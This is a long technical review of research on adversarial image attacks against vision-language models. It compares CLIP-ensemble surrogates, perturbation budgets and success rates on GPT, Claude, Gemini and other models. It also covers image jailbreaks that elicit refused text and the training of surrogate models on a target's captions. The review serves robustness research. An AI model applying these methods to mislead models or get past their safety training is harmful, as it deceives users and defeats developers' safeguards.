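Adding a fourth CLIP encoder raised O-Attack's average only from 81.4% to 82.2%. With one or two encoders, O-Attack averaged between 60.0% and 74.9%, and even the lowest of these scores beat M-Attack with all three. The older objectives, FRA-Attack and M-Attack, depend far more on the ensemble. When Yuan and colleagues used the 16-pixel encoder alone, FRA-Attack's score on GPT-5.4 fell from 44.5% to 6%, and M-Attack's fell to 2%.

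The altered images affect question answering as well as captioning. In a separate test with 300 photographs and questions about them, O-Attack cut the six models' average accuracy from 60.7% to 16.1%. M-Attack cut it to 29.3%, so the older method was already good at causing wrong answers, but it was much worse at producing the particular description the attacker wanted. Nie and colleagues also found that such images can make these models unreliable at moderating uploaded pictures.

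On another 14 models, many of them open, O-Attack averaged 81.7%. The clear exception was ByteDance's Seed 2.0 Lite, at 49.2%, although M-Attack reached only 12.6% on that model. In several of the published examples, Seed called the picture distorted or edited but still named the intended objects. For a marina scene, it described narrow boats on calm water in a "distorted, glitched image". It is unclear from the examples whether Seed's encoder differs from CLIP or whether ByteDance trained the model to detect such artefacts. A distilled surrogate would have much to learn only if the encoder is unusual.

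### How much of M-Attack's fall comes from newer targets

M-Attack's success rates of 95% on GPT-4o and 29.1% on GPT-5.4 are not directly comparable, because Li and colleagues used a threshold of 0.3 and Nie and colleagues used 0.5. The M-Attack paper also reports results for 1,000 images at several thresholds, which allow a fairer comparison.

On the larger set, M-Attack succeeded against GPT-4o on 86.8% of images at a threshold of 0.3 and on 61.4% at 0.5. About 8 points of the 66-point fall therefore come from the larger set of images, and 25 from the stricter threshold. The other 32 come from the newer target and any differences in the judge and the intended images.

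After the same correction, the results for the other companies are different. At 0.5, M-Attack's success rate fell slightly for Gemini, from 44.4% of images on Gemini 2.0 Flash to 38.2% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite. For Claude, it rose from 5.5% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet to 42.8% on Claude Sonnet 4.6. Newer models are not generally harder to mislead with public encoders, and the newer Claude model seems to be easier to mislead.

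Anthropic does not disclose what changed in Claude's vision system, but a shift this large suggests that how a model processes images can change a lot between versions. An attacker who had trained a surrogate on Claude 3.5's answers would have used those queries on a model that behaved very differently from its successors. Meanwhile, the three public encoders became more effective with no extra work.

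### Smaller perturbations

People can often tell that an image has been altered at 16/255. In a study in *Pushing the Frontier*, participants identified 42% of the images altered by M-Attack-V2 and wrongly flagged about 2% of the clean ones. At 8/255 they identified 27%. An attacker who wants to avoid notice therefore has a reason to use a smaller perturbation, but success rates then fall sharply.

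Nie and colleagues tested three budgets on the first six models in the table:

| Budget | M-Attack | M-Attack-V2 | O-Attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8/255 | 12.2% | 33.2% | 47.7% |
| 12/255 | 29.7% | 55.7% | 67.3% |
| 16/255 | 39.7% | 69.2% | 81.4% |

Halving the budget lowered O-Attack's success rate by 34 points on average, but the drop varied widely. The rate fell from 77.2% to 52% on GPT-5.4 and from 79.7% to 25% on Kimi K2.5. The rates at the two smaller budgets are again whole numbers, so they probably come from about 100 pairs.

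The objective matters relatively more when the perturbation budget is small. O-Attack succeeded about twice as often as M-Attack at 16/255 and about four times as often at 8/255. Knowledge of the target could also help more at 8/255, where O-Attack still fails on 52% of images.

### More reasoning

Many of the newer models can reason at length before they answer. In 2025, Li and colleagues found that reasoning gave Claude 3.7 little protection against M-Attack, which succeeded on 37% of images without reasoning and 35% with it. They suggest that this is because the reasoning takes place in text, while both versions share the same vision components.

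Nie and colleagues tested GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 at five levels of reasoning effort, from none to extra high. Attack success did not fall consistently with more reasoning on either model, which suggests that reasoning is not a reliable defence. On GPT-5.5, O-Attack succeeded on 64% of images without reasoning and 70% at high effort. With about 100 images, this gap could easily be chance, so it is weak evidence that reasoning makes the model more vulnerable.

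Yuan and colleagues tested four attacks on 1,000 pairs and found that turning reasoning on changed each attack's success rate by less than 4 points. FRA-Attack's success rate went from 44.5% to 46.1% on GPT-5.4, from 76.8% to 74.0% on Claude Opus 4.6, and from 50.8% to 51.0% on Gemini 3 Flash.

OpenAI's o3 was a harder test because it can zoom in on parts of an image while it reasons. M-Attack-V2 still succeeded on 98% of images at a threshold of 0.3. In one example from *Pushing the Frontier*, o3 flagged the centre of the picture as uncertain and inspected it more closely, but its final answer was still close to the attacker's target image. Further reasoning does little to correct the answer when the features passed to the language model already represent the wrong scene.

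### GPT-6 and its contemporaries

*Pushing the Frontier* also covers a later generation of targets. The table gives success rates at a threshold of 0.3 and a budget of 16/255, first on 100 image pairs and then on 1,000, except for Claude, which was tested only on the 100. OpenAI's models and Claude ran at low reasoning effort.

| Target | M-Attack | FOA-Attack | M-Attack-V2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 40% / 28% | 44% / 36% | 60% / 53% |
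| GPT-6.1 Sol | 40% / 26% | 45% / 33% | 61% / 52% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 24% / 32% | 22% / 24% | 76% / 61% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 85% / – | 87% / – | 97% / – |
| Grok 4.7 | 95% / 87% | 97% / 91% | 98% / 97% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 88% / 72% | 92% / 78% | 95% / 88% |

OpenAI's newer models seem harder to attack with public CLIP encoders. The threshold cannot explain their low rates here, because M-Attack had succeeded on 98% of images against GPT-5 at low reasoning effort with the same threshold and budget. The two tests used different judges, GPT-4o for the older model and GPT-6.1 Sol for the newer ones, but a stricter judge would not explain why Claude, Grok and Gemini remained so easy to attack.

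Full matches, in which a model mentioned all of the intended image's keywords, were rarer. On 100 pairs, M-Attack-V2 achieved them in 20% of cases against GPT-6 Astra and 48% against Claude Sonnet 5.5.

The smaller test is noisy. In another part of the paper, with apparently the same settings, M-Attack-V2 scored 68% instead of 60% on GPT-6 Astra, and 58% instead of 76% on GPT-6 Luna. The results for 1,000 pairs are more reliable.

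The gap between the companies' models widens at smaller perturbation budgets. At 8/255, M-Attack-V2 succeeded on 98% of images against Grok 4.7 and on 44% to 51% against the three OpenAI models. At 4/255, it succeeded on 57% against Grok and on at most 20% against OpenAI's models.

This comparison leaves out O-Attack, which had its largest lead over M-Attack-V2 on GPT-5.4, so attacks on GPT-6 can probably exceed a success rate of 52% or 53%. When the researchers added a small open VLM and a public encoder from outside the CLIP family to the four CLIP encoders of M-Attack-V2, success on GPT-6 Astra rose from 60% to 73%.

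### What a distilled surrogate has to beat

Yuan and colleagues also ran the older attacks by Zhao, Dong, Guo and their colleagues on 100 pairs. At a threshold of 0.5, none succeeded on more than 1% of images against any of the six closed models, including GPT-5.4. These baselines are so weak that a distilled surrogate would look impressive beside them even if it had learned very little about the target.

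If a distilled surrogate reached 50% on GPT-5.4 under the conditions that Nie and colleagues used, it would be about 50 points ahead of the attacks from 2023 and 21 ahead of M-Attack, but 27 behind O-Attack, which needs no training data from the target. The relevant baseline for judging whether distillation helped is the best current ensemble method, because an attacker can use that method without distilling anything.

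The comparison should also use the same objective for both surrogates. If a researcher attacked the distilled surrogate with O-Attack and the public encoders with M-Attack, the change of objective could explain the whole difference in results. Using O-Attack for both could still skew the comparison, because its captions require a text encoder that shares an embedding space with the image encoder. A distilled surrogate with only an image encoder could not use the captions, which added 17 points on the public ensemble.

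O-Attack also needs little compute, taking about 245 seconds per image on a single RTX 4090, a consumer graphics card. A version with three crops instead of ten takes 86 seconds and averages 71.7% on the six models. At 16/255, a perfect distilled surrogate could add at most 14 points on Grok 4.3 and 23 on GPT-5.4. It could add up to 51 on Seed 2.0 Lite, and up to 75 on Kimi K2.5 at 8/255, so a test of distillation would be most informative in those two conditions.

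## Targets with other encoders, and whole open models as surrogates

Attacks computed on CLIP should work worst against a VLM whose image encoder has little in common with CLIP. Outsiders cannot inspect the encoders of GPT or Claude, but the encoders of open VLMs are public, so researchers can measure how much a mismatch weakens an attack. They can also test a rough stand-in for distillation by computing the adversarial image on a whole open VLM, including its language model, instead of on an encoder alone.

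### What a different encoder costs

Zhang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *Grounding-Driven Attack*, point out that an attack transfers to a VLM only if the perturbation changes the output of the target's encoder and this change survives the projector and the language model and alters the text. They tested untargeted attacks on six open VLMs, using 1,000 photographs and a budget of 8/255. An attack succeeded if a judge decided that the caption of the altered image could no longer describe the original photograph.

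The table compares two attacks computed on a single CLIP encoder, ViT-L/14, with one computed on all of BLIP-2. VT-Attack, an older method, distorts the patch vectors and the relations between them. GDA is the paper's own method.

| Target | Target's encoder | VT-Attack on CLIP | GDA on CLIP | Attack on whole BLIP-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenFlamingo | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 99.8% | 99.8% | 59.4% |
| LLaVA | CLIP ViT-L/14 | 46.0% | 55.4% | 28.4% |
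| InternVL3 | InternViT | 31.6% | 41.2% | 23.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | Qwen's own | 31.4% | 39.0% | 26.8% |
| BLIP-2 | EVA-CLIP | 27.6% | 38.6% | 84.4% |
| Kimi-VL | MoonViT | 28.2% | 33.2% | 23.2% |

Both CLIP attacks did best on OpenFlamingo and LLaVA, the two targets that use the surrogate's own encoder. The OpenFlamingo results exaggerate the difference because it is a weak model, which misclassified 54% of unaltered pictures in a separate test. LLaVA is a fairer comparison, and VT-Attack's success rate was 14 to 18 points higher on it than on the four VLMs with other encoders.

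Zhang and colleagues also kept LLaVA as the target and changed the surrogate. GDA succeeded on 55.4% of images with LLaVA's own encoder, 36.6% with a smaller CLIP model, 34.2% with SigLIP and 19.6% with DINOv2, which Meta trained on images without captions. The success rate fell 19 points when the smaller CLIP model replaced the exact encoder, but only another 2 when SigLIP replaced the smaller CLIP model. The comparison is rough because these encoders differ in size as well as in training, but it suggests that a surrogate has to resemble the target's encoder very closely for the resemblance to help much.

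GDA outperforms VT-Attack partly because of how its budget is distributed. It uses CLIP to find the parts of the picture that best match the caption and allows larger changes there, so 8/255 is only the average limit. According to the paper's formula, a pixel with three times the average relevance can change by almost 21/255. When Zhang and colleagues gave every pixel the same limit, GDA's success rate fell to 48.8% on LLaVA, 35.4% on InternVL3 and 31.2% on Qwen2.5-VL, close to VT-Attack's rates.

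To explain the poor transfer, they compared which patches of an image matter most to different models. They took the top fifth of patches for each model, then divided the number of patches in both sets by the number in at least one. SigLIP and the large CLIP model scored 0.156. Two randomly chosen fifths would score about 0.11, so the encoders agreed only slightly more than chance. LLaVA and its own CLIP encoder scored 0.112, about the same as chance. So even an attacker who has the target's exact encoder may not know which parts of the image the language model will use.

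*Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish* reports a steeper drop in success between encoders. Its attack alters a product photograph so that a shopping agent picks the more expensive of two products. The success rate was 82% on the CLIP reference, 52% on EVA-CLIP, 45% on SigLIP and 39% on InternViT. But the 82% was measured on an agent whose own model was one of the surrogates, so the attacker had its weights. Some of the drop would probably occur on any unfamiliar model, whatever its encoder. The paper calls this comparison preliminary and its figures descriptive.

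A mismatch seems to matter much less when the attacker uses several encoders. In a test of different budgets, GDA with a single CLIP encoder reached at most 20% on GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, even at 16/255. With three CLIP encoders and random image transformations, it reached 80.0% on GPT-4o, 66.8% on Gemini and 81.7% on GPT-5.4. These attacks are untargeted, but Nie and colleagues' average of 77% on ten models suggests that targeted attacks can also overcome much of the mismatch.

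### A whole VLM as the surrogate

Distillation from captions or answers usually produces a complete VLM, with an encoder and a language model. This lets the attacker optimise the answer directly. If z₁ to z_m are the words the attacker wants, x + δ is the altered image and q is the question, the attacker looks for the perturbation that minimises

−[ log p(z₁ | x + δ, q) + … + log p(z_m | x + δ, q, z₁ … z_{m−1}) ].

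Each term is small when the surrogate gives a high probability to the next word the attacker wants. The gradient passes back through the language model, the projector and the encoder to the pixels, so it reflects which parts of the picture the language model uses. This could solve the problem Zhang and colleagues found with LLaVA. But the perturbation can now overfit to the surrogate's language model as well as to its encoder.

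The attack on BLIP-2 in the table is an untargeted version that makes the original answer unlikely. It succeeded on 84.4% of images against BLIP-2 itself, but did worse than VT-Attack on every other open model. In an image classification test, it caused GPT-4o to misclassify 12.4% of images and Gemini 2.0 Flash 15.4%, while VT-Attack reached about 27% on both. Dong and colleagues had seen the same pattern on Bard, where attacks using three encoders succeeded more than twice as often as attacks using three whole VLMs.

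However, the BLIP-2 attack dates from 2023 and does little to improve transfer. One of the CLIP attacks that Zhang and colleagues ran was the method from the Bard experiments, limited to one encoder. Its scores on Qwen2.5-VL, InternVL3 and Kimi-VL were within 2 points of the BLIP-2 attack's. Including the language model therefore made little difference when the attacks were equally simple.

Several whole VLMs can work considerably better as surrogates than one. In *Penny Wise, Pixel Foolish*, an attack using two VLMs succeeded against GPT-4o in 41% of 200 shopping scenarios, far more than with either VLM alone. The paper also tested X-Transfer, an attack by Huang and colleagues that uses only CLIP encoders, on the same task. It succeeded in 36% of scenarios, but with a sample of 200, the 5-point gap could be chance.

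The shopping attack combines a term for the agent's answer with a term for the encoder's output. Against an agent whose weights the attacker had, the answer term alone succeeded in 45% of scenarios, the encoder term alone in 39%, and both together in 82%. The agent has to click on a particular position on the screen, which an image encoder alone cannot predict, so a surrogate with a language model is more useful here than in an attack that only changes a caption.

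Attackers can also use whole open VLMs to craft images that disrupt a commercial model's answers. *Adversarial Confusion Attack* (Hościłowicz, 2025) used a basic optimization method to craft perturbations on an ensemble of open VLMs, and these transferred to GPT-5.1. Confusing a model is easier than making it give a chosen description, so this result does not show that whole VLMs are good surrogates for targeted attacks.

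### Adding other kinds of model to CLIP

An attacker can combine encoders and VLMs as surrogates. In *Multi-Paradigm Collaborative Adversarial Attack Against Multi-Modal Large Language Models*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) kept the three CLIP encoders of M-Attack and added DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B, a small open VLM. They argue that the added models differ from CLIP in what they learn: DINOv2 learns visual structure from images alone, and InternVL3 learns to connect images with language and reasoning.

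MPCAttack scales the vectors from each of the three kinds of model to length 1 and joins them into one long vector. The cosine similarity of two joined vectors is then the average of the three separate similarities, so a model with longer vectors doesn't count for more. The attack then raises the similarity to the intended picture and lowers the similarity to the original.

MPCAttack uses InternVL3's image features but does not optimise the model's answers. InternVL3's language model only captions the original and target images, and CLIP's text encoder converts those captions into vectors. The method therefore tests whether a VLM's image features are useful, but gives little evidence about using its language model to guide the perturbation.

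Li, Xu and colleagues also added both extra models to M-Attack and FOA-Attack to separate their effect from that of the new method. The table gives targeted success rates on 1,000 images, with a perturbation budget of 16/255 and a threshold of 0.5.

| Target | M-Attack | M-Attack with both models | FOA-Attack | FOA-Attack with both models | MPCAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 17.3% | 24.2% | 20.0% | 32.7% | 32.5% |
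| InternVL3-8B | 68.1% | 79.7% | 72.3% | 84.3% | 88.7% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 59.9% | 69.6% | 63.8% | 72.9% | 73.9% |
| GLM-4.1V-9B | 31.0% | 33.0% | 38.3% | 42.4% | 58.2% |
| Average | 44.1% | 51.6% | 48.6% | 58.1% | 63.3% |

The extra models added 7.5 points to M-Attack's average and 9.5 to FOA-Attack's. InternVL3-8B belongs to the same family as one of the added models, so some of the gain on it may come from that resemblance. But FOA-Attack gained slightly more on Qwen2.5-VL, which comes from another company, than on InternVL3-8B. On GLM-4.1V, the extra models helped much less than the change of method did.

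The table does not show how much each added model contributed. In further tests of MPCAttack, removing any of the three kinds of model lowered the success rate, and removing CLIP lowered it most, even though many of the targets use other encoders. Replacing CLIP with SigLIP 2 weakened the attack, while replacing InternVL3-1B with a 2-billion-parameter version strengthened it. To be worth building, a distilled surrogate would have to add more than DINOv2 and InternVL3-1B do, because anyone can download those two without querying the target.

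MPCAttack uses a more varied set of public models than FOA-Attack, which uses three CLIP encoders. Its lead over FOA-Attack varied widely across commercial models. MPCAttack reached 78.4% on GPT-4o against FOA-Attack's 63.9%, 88.0% against 69.3% on GPT-5, and 78.9% against 50.4% on Gemini 2.0. The lead was smallest on Claude 3.5, the hardest target for both attacks, at 8.2% against 7.3%.

A high success rate in untargeted attacks is poor evidence that a surrogate resembles the target. MPCAttack succeeded on 66.7% of images against Claude 3.5 in the untargeted test, but two weak attacks that almost never produced the intended description on any model also scored 42% and 36% on Claude, compared with 13% and 7% on GPT-4o. Claude's description of an altered picture apparently changes easily, even when the perturbation does not convey anything in particular.

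### Questions about details and text in images

An adversarial image can mislead an encoder about its main subject and still let the VLM answer other questions correctly. *On the Robustness of Large Multimodal Models Against Image Adversarial Attacks* (2023) measured both effects on LLaVA. At the higher of two attack strengths, the attack cut the encoder's accuracy at recognising the main object from 89% to 7%, but cut LLaVA's accuracy on questions about the pictures only from 78% to 51%. The attack did more damage on questions about the main object.

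Distillation might help here, because a surrogate that has learned the target's answers could provide gradients for the exact question the attacker cares about, while matching whole images with CLIP mostly captures the general scene. But attacks that use public encoders can also cause specific wrong answers if the attacker chooses the intended content carefully.

*Omni-Attack* (2026) does this for questions such as what date is on a receipt. A language model makes up a plausible wrong answer, and the attack changes only the area around the text that contains the right answer. To find this area, the method removes each piece of text in turn and checks whether a VLM can still answer the question. The surrogates are CLIP and SigLIP encoders, with no language model among them.

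At a budget of 16/255, the attack on selected areas of the image succeeded on 38.5% of text-reading questions against GPT-4o and 19.5% against Claude 3.5. Checking the selected areas by hand raised the rates only slightly, to 41.0% and 20.3%. When the attack could change the whole image, the rates fell to 1.5% and 0%. The paper suggests that an attack on too large an area may change other information in the picture instead.

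Almost all of this improvement came from knowing where the answer was in the picture, which the attacker can find out without knowing anything about the target's encoder. A distilled surrogate might raise the rates further, especially on Claude, but a fair comparison would have to restrict both attacks to the same area.

*Omni-Attack* also uses a stricter rule than earlier work when the goal is to change the main object. The judge classifies the target's description as fitting the original category, the intended one, both or neither, and the attack succeeds only if the description fits the intended category alone. One attack was meant to turn a memorial plaque into a freight car. It failed because the target described a freight car with graffiti but also a panel with the history of a church. Earlier attacks scored substantially lower under this rule than in their own papers, so many of their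 reported successes may have added new content without removing the old.

### Eliciting forbidden text

The attacks described so far change what a VLM reports about a picture or what it does as a result, whereas a jailbreak aims to make the model write text that its developer trained it to refuse. In *Failures to Find Transferable Image Jailbreaks Between Vision-Language Models*, Schaeffer, Valentine and colleagues (2024) looked for images that would jailbreak one VLM and also work on others. They tested more than 40 open VLMs and optimised the surrogate's answers directly, as a distilled surrogate would allow.

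The images always worked on the VLMs whose weights the researchers had used, but hardly ever on any other. Sharing an image encoder or a language model with the target did not help. Images computed on eight VLMs together worked on all eight but still failed on VLMs outside the group. For captions, by contrast, a larger or more varied ensemble usually improves transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues then tried targets that were nearly identical to the surrogate. They started several VLMs from the same weights and trained some of them on additional data. The targets' harmfulness score was about 15% without an attack. An image computed on the original VLM raised it to 40–60%, compared with about 87.5% on the original.

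Further training on the same data also weakened the effect. An image computed on a VLM after one pass through the data raised the same VLM's score after three passes from about 30% without an attack to only about 40%. The image did not transfer at all to a target that had the same starting weights but was trained in two stages instead of one. Transfer was strong only when the attack used eight near-copies of the target together, and even this failed on the two-stage model.

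A model distilled from a commercial target's captions or answers would probably differ from the target much more than these near-copies did, because the attacker does not know the target's architecture or starting weights. If small differences in training are enough to stop a jailbreak from transferring, imitating the target's answers alone is unlikely to make one transfer.

Schaeffer and colleagues do not claim that transferable image jailbreaks are impossible, and say they have no clear explanation for the failures. One possible reason is that to change a caption, an image only has to resemble another ordinary picture, which most encoders can recognise. No ordinary picture makes a model ignore its training, so optimizing a jailbreak image may rely on details of the surrogate's weights.

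Later work supports the view that a close match between surrogate and target matters. *Mosaic* (Lan, Shen and colleagues, 2026) elicited forbidden text from two open VLMs more often when the surrogate came from the same family as the target. It also succeeded in 67% to 71% of cases on commercial models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, but it changed the request text and used feedback from the targets, so these rates do not measure the transfer of images alone.

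### Open models trained on GPT-4V's captions

Some open VLMs are already partly distilled from a commercial model. The ShareGPT4V dataset, released in 2023, contains about 100,000 image captions written by GPT-4V. A captioning model trained on these captions then described about 1.2 million images. Another dataset, LVIS-Instruct-4V, contains instructions and answers that GPT-4V generated from images. An attacker who downloads a VLM trained on such data gets a partly distilled surrogate without querying GPT-4V.

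Researchers could use these models to test cheaply whether training on a commercial model's captions improves a surrogate. In an experiment close to this test, Schaeffer and colleagues computed a jailbreak on a VLM trained on LLaVA's data, then tried it on a VLM that had the same starting weights but had also been trained on LVIS-Instruct-4V. The jailbreak partially transferred, which shows that the two VLMs remained similar in some respects. Because all the targets were open models, the experiment does not show whether the extra data brought the second VLM closer to GPT-4V.

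The comparisons by Zhang and colleagues and by Li, Xu and colleagues do not settle this either, because their surrogates differ in many ways besides their captions. In a clean test, researchers would train two identical VLMs on the same images, one with GPT-4V's captions and the other with human captions. They would then use the same attack on both and send the resulting images to GPT-4V. Even if the surrogate trained on GPT-4V's captions did better, its advantage might not extend to OpenAI's later models.

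Such a test would also have to specify which parts of the VLM are trained on the captions. In the VLMs that Schaeffer and colleagues used, this training adjusts the connector and the language model but leaves the image encoder unchanged. Both VLMs in the test would then have the same encoder, and an attack on the encoder alone would produce the same image for both. GPT-4V's captions could make a difference only if the training also changed the encoder, or if the attacker optimised the image to change the VLM's answers.

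## Training a surrogate on a commercial model's captions or answers

Open VLMs trained on GPT-4V's captions picked up some of its behaviour as a by-product. An attacker can copy a target's behaviour deliberately by sending it pictures, recording what it writes, and training a second model, the student, on those outputs. The idea is older than VLMs, and the first experiments had very high success rates.

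### Substitutes for online classifiers

Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016) attacked image classifiers that they could reach only over the internet in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*. Each query returned a single label, such as "7" for a handwritten digit. They started with 150 digits, queried the target for their labels, and trained a small neural network on the results. They then used the network's gradients to find which pixel changes affected its answer most, shifted each image in that direction, queried the target for labels on the shifted copies, and retrained the network on the larger set.

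Each round doubled the set, so six rounds turned 100 starting images into 6,400. The researchers had also tried using random noise to choose their queries, but the student could not learn from the resulting labels. Shifted images are more useful because they lie where the student's answer is most sensitive, and the target's labels help most there.

The first target, a classifier hosted by MetaMind, misread 84% of the images computed on the student. When the student's training started from 100 digits drawn on a laptop trackpad, the target misread 79%. Papernot and colleagues then attacked classifiers hosted by Amazon and Google, using either a neural network or logistic regression, a much simpler classifier, as the student. The table shows how often the targets misread the images. For the middle row, the researchers used a method that required fewer queries.

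| Queries | Amazon, neural network | Amazon, logistic regression | Google, neural network | Google, logistic regression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 800 | 87.4% | 96.2% | 84.5% | 88.9% |
| 2,000 | 95.7% | 95.8% | 91.6% | 97.7% |
| 6,400 | 96.8% | 96.4% | 97.2% | 92.1% |

Amazon's documentation described its classifier as a logistic regression. With 800 queries, the logistic regression student did 9 points better than the neural network student, but with 6,400 queries the two performed equally well. In this case, at least, using the same type of model as the target mattered mainly when there were few labels.

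These rates are weak evidence of how well such attacks would work on commercial VLMs. The attacks were untargeted, and they changed pixels by up to 0.3 of the full range, or about 76 steps out of 255, nearly five times the usual budget of 16. The target models only classified ten digits, and Papernot and colleagues had supplied the images on which the services trained them. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) notes that Google intended the service attacked here for customers' own data, whereas its Cloud Vision service used a model that Google had trained on a large dataset of its own.

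A more accurate student was not necessarily a better surrogate. In a test with traffic signs, one student recognised 60% of the signs and two others recognised 71%, but adversarial images computed on the weaker student transferred about as well or better.

### From labels to sentences

A VLM answers in sentences, so its student has to learn to predict text. Suppose the attacker sends an image x with a question q, and the target answers with the words t₁ to t_m. Training adjusts the student's weights to minimise

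−[ log p(t₁ | x, q) + log p(t₂ | x, q, t₁) + … + log p(t_m | x, q, t₁ … t_{m−1}) ]

over all the collected answers. Shen, Zhuang and colleagues (2025), in *Medical Multimodal Model Stealing Attacks via Adversarial Domain Alignment*, use this loss to copy a medical VLM. If training raises the probability of a word that the target wrote from 0.25 to 0.5, for example, that word's term falls from 1.39 to 0.69.

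The formula has the same form as the one for attacking a whole VLM's answer. Training adjusts the surrogate's weights to fit the target model's words on fixed images, while the attack keeps those weights fixed and adjusts the pixels to fit words the attacker chose.

Ordinary distillation trains the student on the target's probabilities for all possible answers. A student trained only on the target's written answers gets much less information. In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) measured the difference on text classifiers built from BERT, a public language model. They trained students on the target's answers, used the students to find typing errors that changed the classification, and sent the misspelled texts to the target.

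When the target returned only its top label instead of probabilities, transfer fell by 8 to 15 points on the four datasets. On news topics, for example, it fell from 47.5% to 33.0%. The students' accuracy on ordinary texts fell by less than 3 points, so an attacker who checked only accuracy would hardly have noticed the drop in transfer.

### What a caption leaves out

Captions show what the target model detects in an image, which details it lists first and which objects it confuses. But they are a very short summary of the encoder's output. An encoder that divides a picture into 196 patches and represents each with 1,024 numbers produces 200,704 numbers, which the language model may reduce to a ten-word caption.

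Two different encoders can therefore lead to the same caption. Suppose the target's encoder recognises dogs by their shape and the student's by their fur. Both models caption a photograph of a dog on a beach "A dog on a beach". If the attacker adds a faint pattern of cat fur to the photograph, the student's caption changes to "A cat on a beach", but the target's stays the same because the dog's outline hasn't changed. More photographs of ordinary dogs would not have exposed the difference, because dogs nearly always have both the shape and the fur. A photograph of a bronze statue of a dog might have, so the choice of query images matters as well as their number.

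Even a target with a single encoder can give the same caption to images for which its word probabilities differ widely. For example, it might give "dog" a probability of 0.97 for a photograph of a dog and 0.55 for a copy altered to move the target halfway towards answering "cat", yet caption both "A dog on a beach". The copy is much more useful to an attacker, because a little more alteration in the same direction would change the caption. A student trained on the captions learns to treat the two images as equivalent. If the target samples its words at random according to their probabilities, the attacker could estimate those probabilities by submitting each image many times and counting the answers, but this multiplies the number of queries.

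Some differences between encoders also don't affect whether an attack transfers. If one encoder's features are a scrambled version of another's, a suitable projector can unscramble them, and the two VLMs will write the same captions even for altered images. The student's features don't have to match the target's numerically, as long as both models respond to the same small image changes in the same way. Captions of ordinary photographs give little evidence of whether they do.

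### Questions that expose the image pipeline

Carefully designed questions can reveal more than captions do. Hu, Bharadwaj and colleagues (2026), in *Steal the Patch Size*, showed VLMs grids of coloured squares and asked how many squares were along each side. When the edges of the squares line up exactly with the edges of the encoder's patches, each patch contains a single colour, the borders between squares are lost, and the model often miscounts.

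Hu and colleagues varied the size of the squares and found that accuracy dropped at multiples of 14 pixels for Claude 3.7, which suggests 14-pixel patches, and at multiples of 16 pixels for GPT-4.1-mini.

GPT-4o showed no regular pattern, probably because it resizes every image to one fixed size. The researchers therefore placed the grids on larger black canvases. On a canvas 448 pixels wide, accuracy dropped every 14 pixels, so the resized image had to be 448/14 = 32 patches wide. To find the resized image's size in pixels, they resized images in advance and checked which size changed GPT-4o's answers least. That size was 512 pixels, which gives patches of 512/32 = 16 pixels.

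A targeted attack then used knowledge of how the target model resizes images, with three public encoders and a budget of 8/255. At each step, the attack simulated that resizing and also tried to make the image fail on the other company's model. The success rate rose from 78.5% to 86.5% on GPT-4o and from 13.5% to 18.5% on Claude 3.7. This gain did not require a student model. The full test took tens of thousands of queries, though far fewer already showed the pattern.

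The grid questions show how a model splits and resizes an image, but not what its encoder has learned to detect inside a patch. A distilled surrogate would have to supply that information.

### When the student's encoder stays frozen

Developers of open VLMs often freeze the image encoder during caption training. If the attacker does the same when training the student, the distillation does not help an attack on the encoder alone.

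An attack through the whole student can use what the student has learned. The gradient that tells the attacker how to change the pixels is then a product:

(effect of pixels on features) × (effect of features on the projector's output) × (effect of that output on the answer's score).

Caption training can change the second and third factors. If the target's captions usually put people before scenery, the student can learn that order, and the attack can concentrate on the features that determine which person appears in the caption. But the first factor depends only on the frozen encoder. If a fine pattern affects the target's encoder but not the student's, it contributes nothing to this gradient, however many captions the attacker collects.

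*InstructTA*, a targeted attack from 2023, assumes that the attacker knows the target's encoder. It combines this encoder with a pretrained projector to form the surrogate. However, an attacker targeting a commercial VLM does not have access to its encoder.

The attacker can also train the student's encoder. The caption loss then changes how the encoder responds to pixels, but it measures only whether the words are right. In the example with the dog, a student whose encoder recognises fur already produces the right caption, so the loss does little to make the encoder recognise shapes. Experiments would be needed to show how close caption training brings an encoder to that of a commercial target.

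### Copying answers and copying mistakes

Attackers need the student to make the same mistakes as the target on altered images, and a student that matches the target's answers on ordinary images may not do this. In *Exploring the Target Distribution for Surrogate-Based Black-Box Attacks*, Moraffah, Sheth and Liu (2022) argue that earlier surrogates had low success because they reproduced the target's outputs only for a given set of inputs.

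Papernot and colleagues trained a digit classifier on adversarial images until it resisted attacks. An attack that used the classifier's own weights and changed pixels by up to 0.3 succeeded on only 0.9% of images. They then trained a student on the classifier's labels. Adversarial images computed on the student fooled the student 94% of the time and the classifier 1.3% of the time. The student had learned to read digits from the labels but had not acquired the classifier's resistance. Attacks computed on a VLM's student could fail in the same way if the developer had trained the VLM on adversarial images.

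The obvious remedy is to include altered images in the training data. In *Model Mimic Attack*, Lukyanov, Perminov and colleagues (2024) start with a photograph, train a student on the target's class probabilities, and compute altered versions of the photograph that fool the student. They send these to the target, add its answers to the training set, train a new student and repeat. Each failed attempt adds an example, close to the photograph, on which the previous student and the target disagreed.

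Lukyanov and colleagues prove that this process must eventually produce an image that transfers. Suppose that, on every training image, the student's probabilities are within η/4 of the target's, and that the difference between the two models grows by at most β per unit of distance. At a new altered image a distance r from an earlier one, the models then differ by less than

η/4 + βr.

All the altered images lie within a limited distance of the original photograph, so an infinite sequence of them must contain images that are arbitrarily close together, and r becomes very small. Once the difference between the models is less than half the gap between the student's scores for its two most likely classes, the target must predict the same wrong class as the student.

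The proof makes strong assumptions. Every student must fit every training image almost perfectly, and the same limit β must hold in every round. The target must return probabilities, and Lukyanov and colleagues say the proof would need significant changes for a target that returns only labels. The attack must also find an image that fools each new student. This in effect assumes that the target is vulnerable near the photograph, because otherwise accurate students would eventually stop being vulnerable too.

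The theorem also doesn't limit the number of rounds. An ordinary photograph has so many pixel values that an enormous number of altered versions can all be far from one another. The guaranteed success could therefore take far more rounds than an attacker could realistically run.

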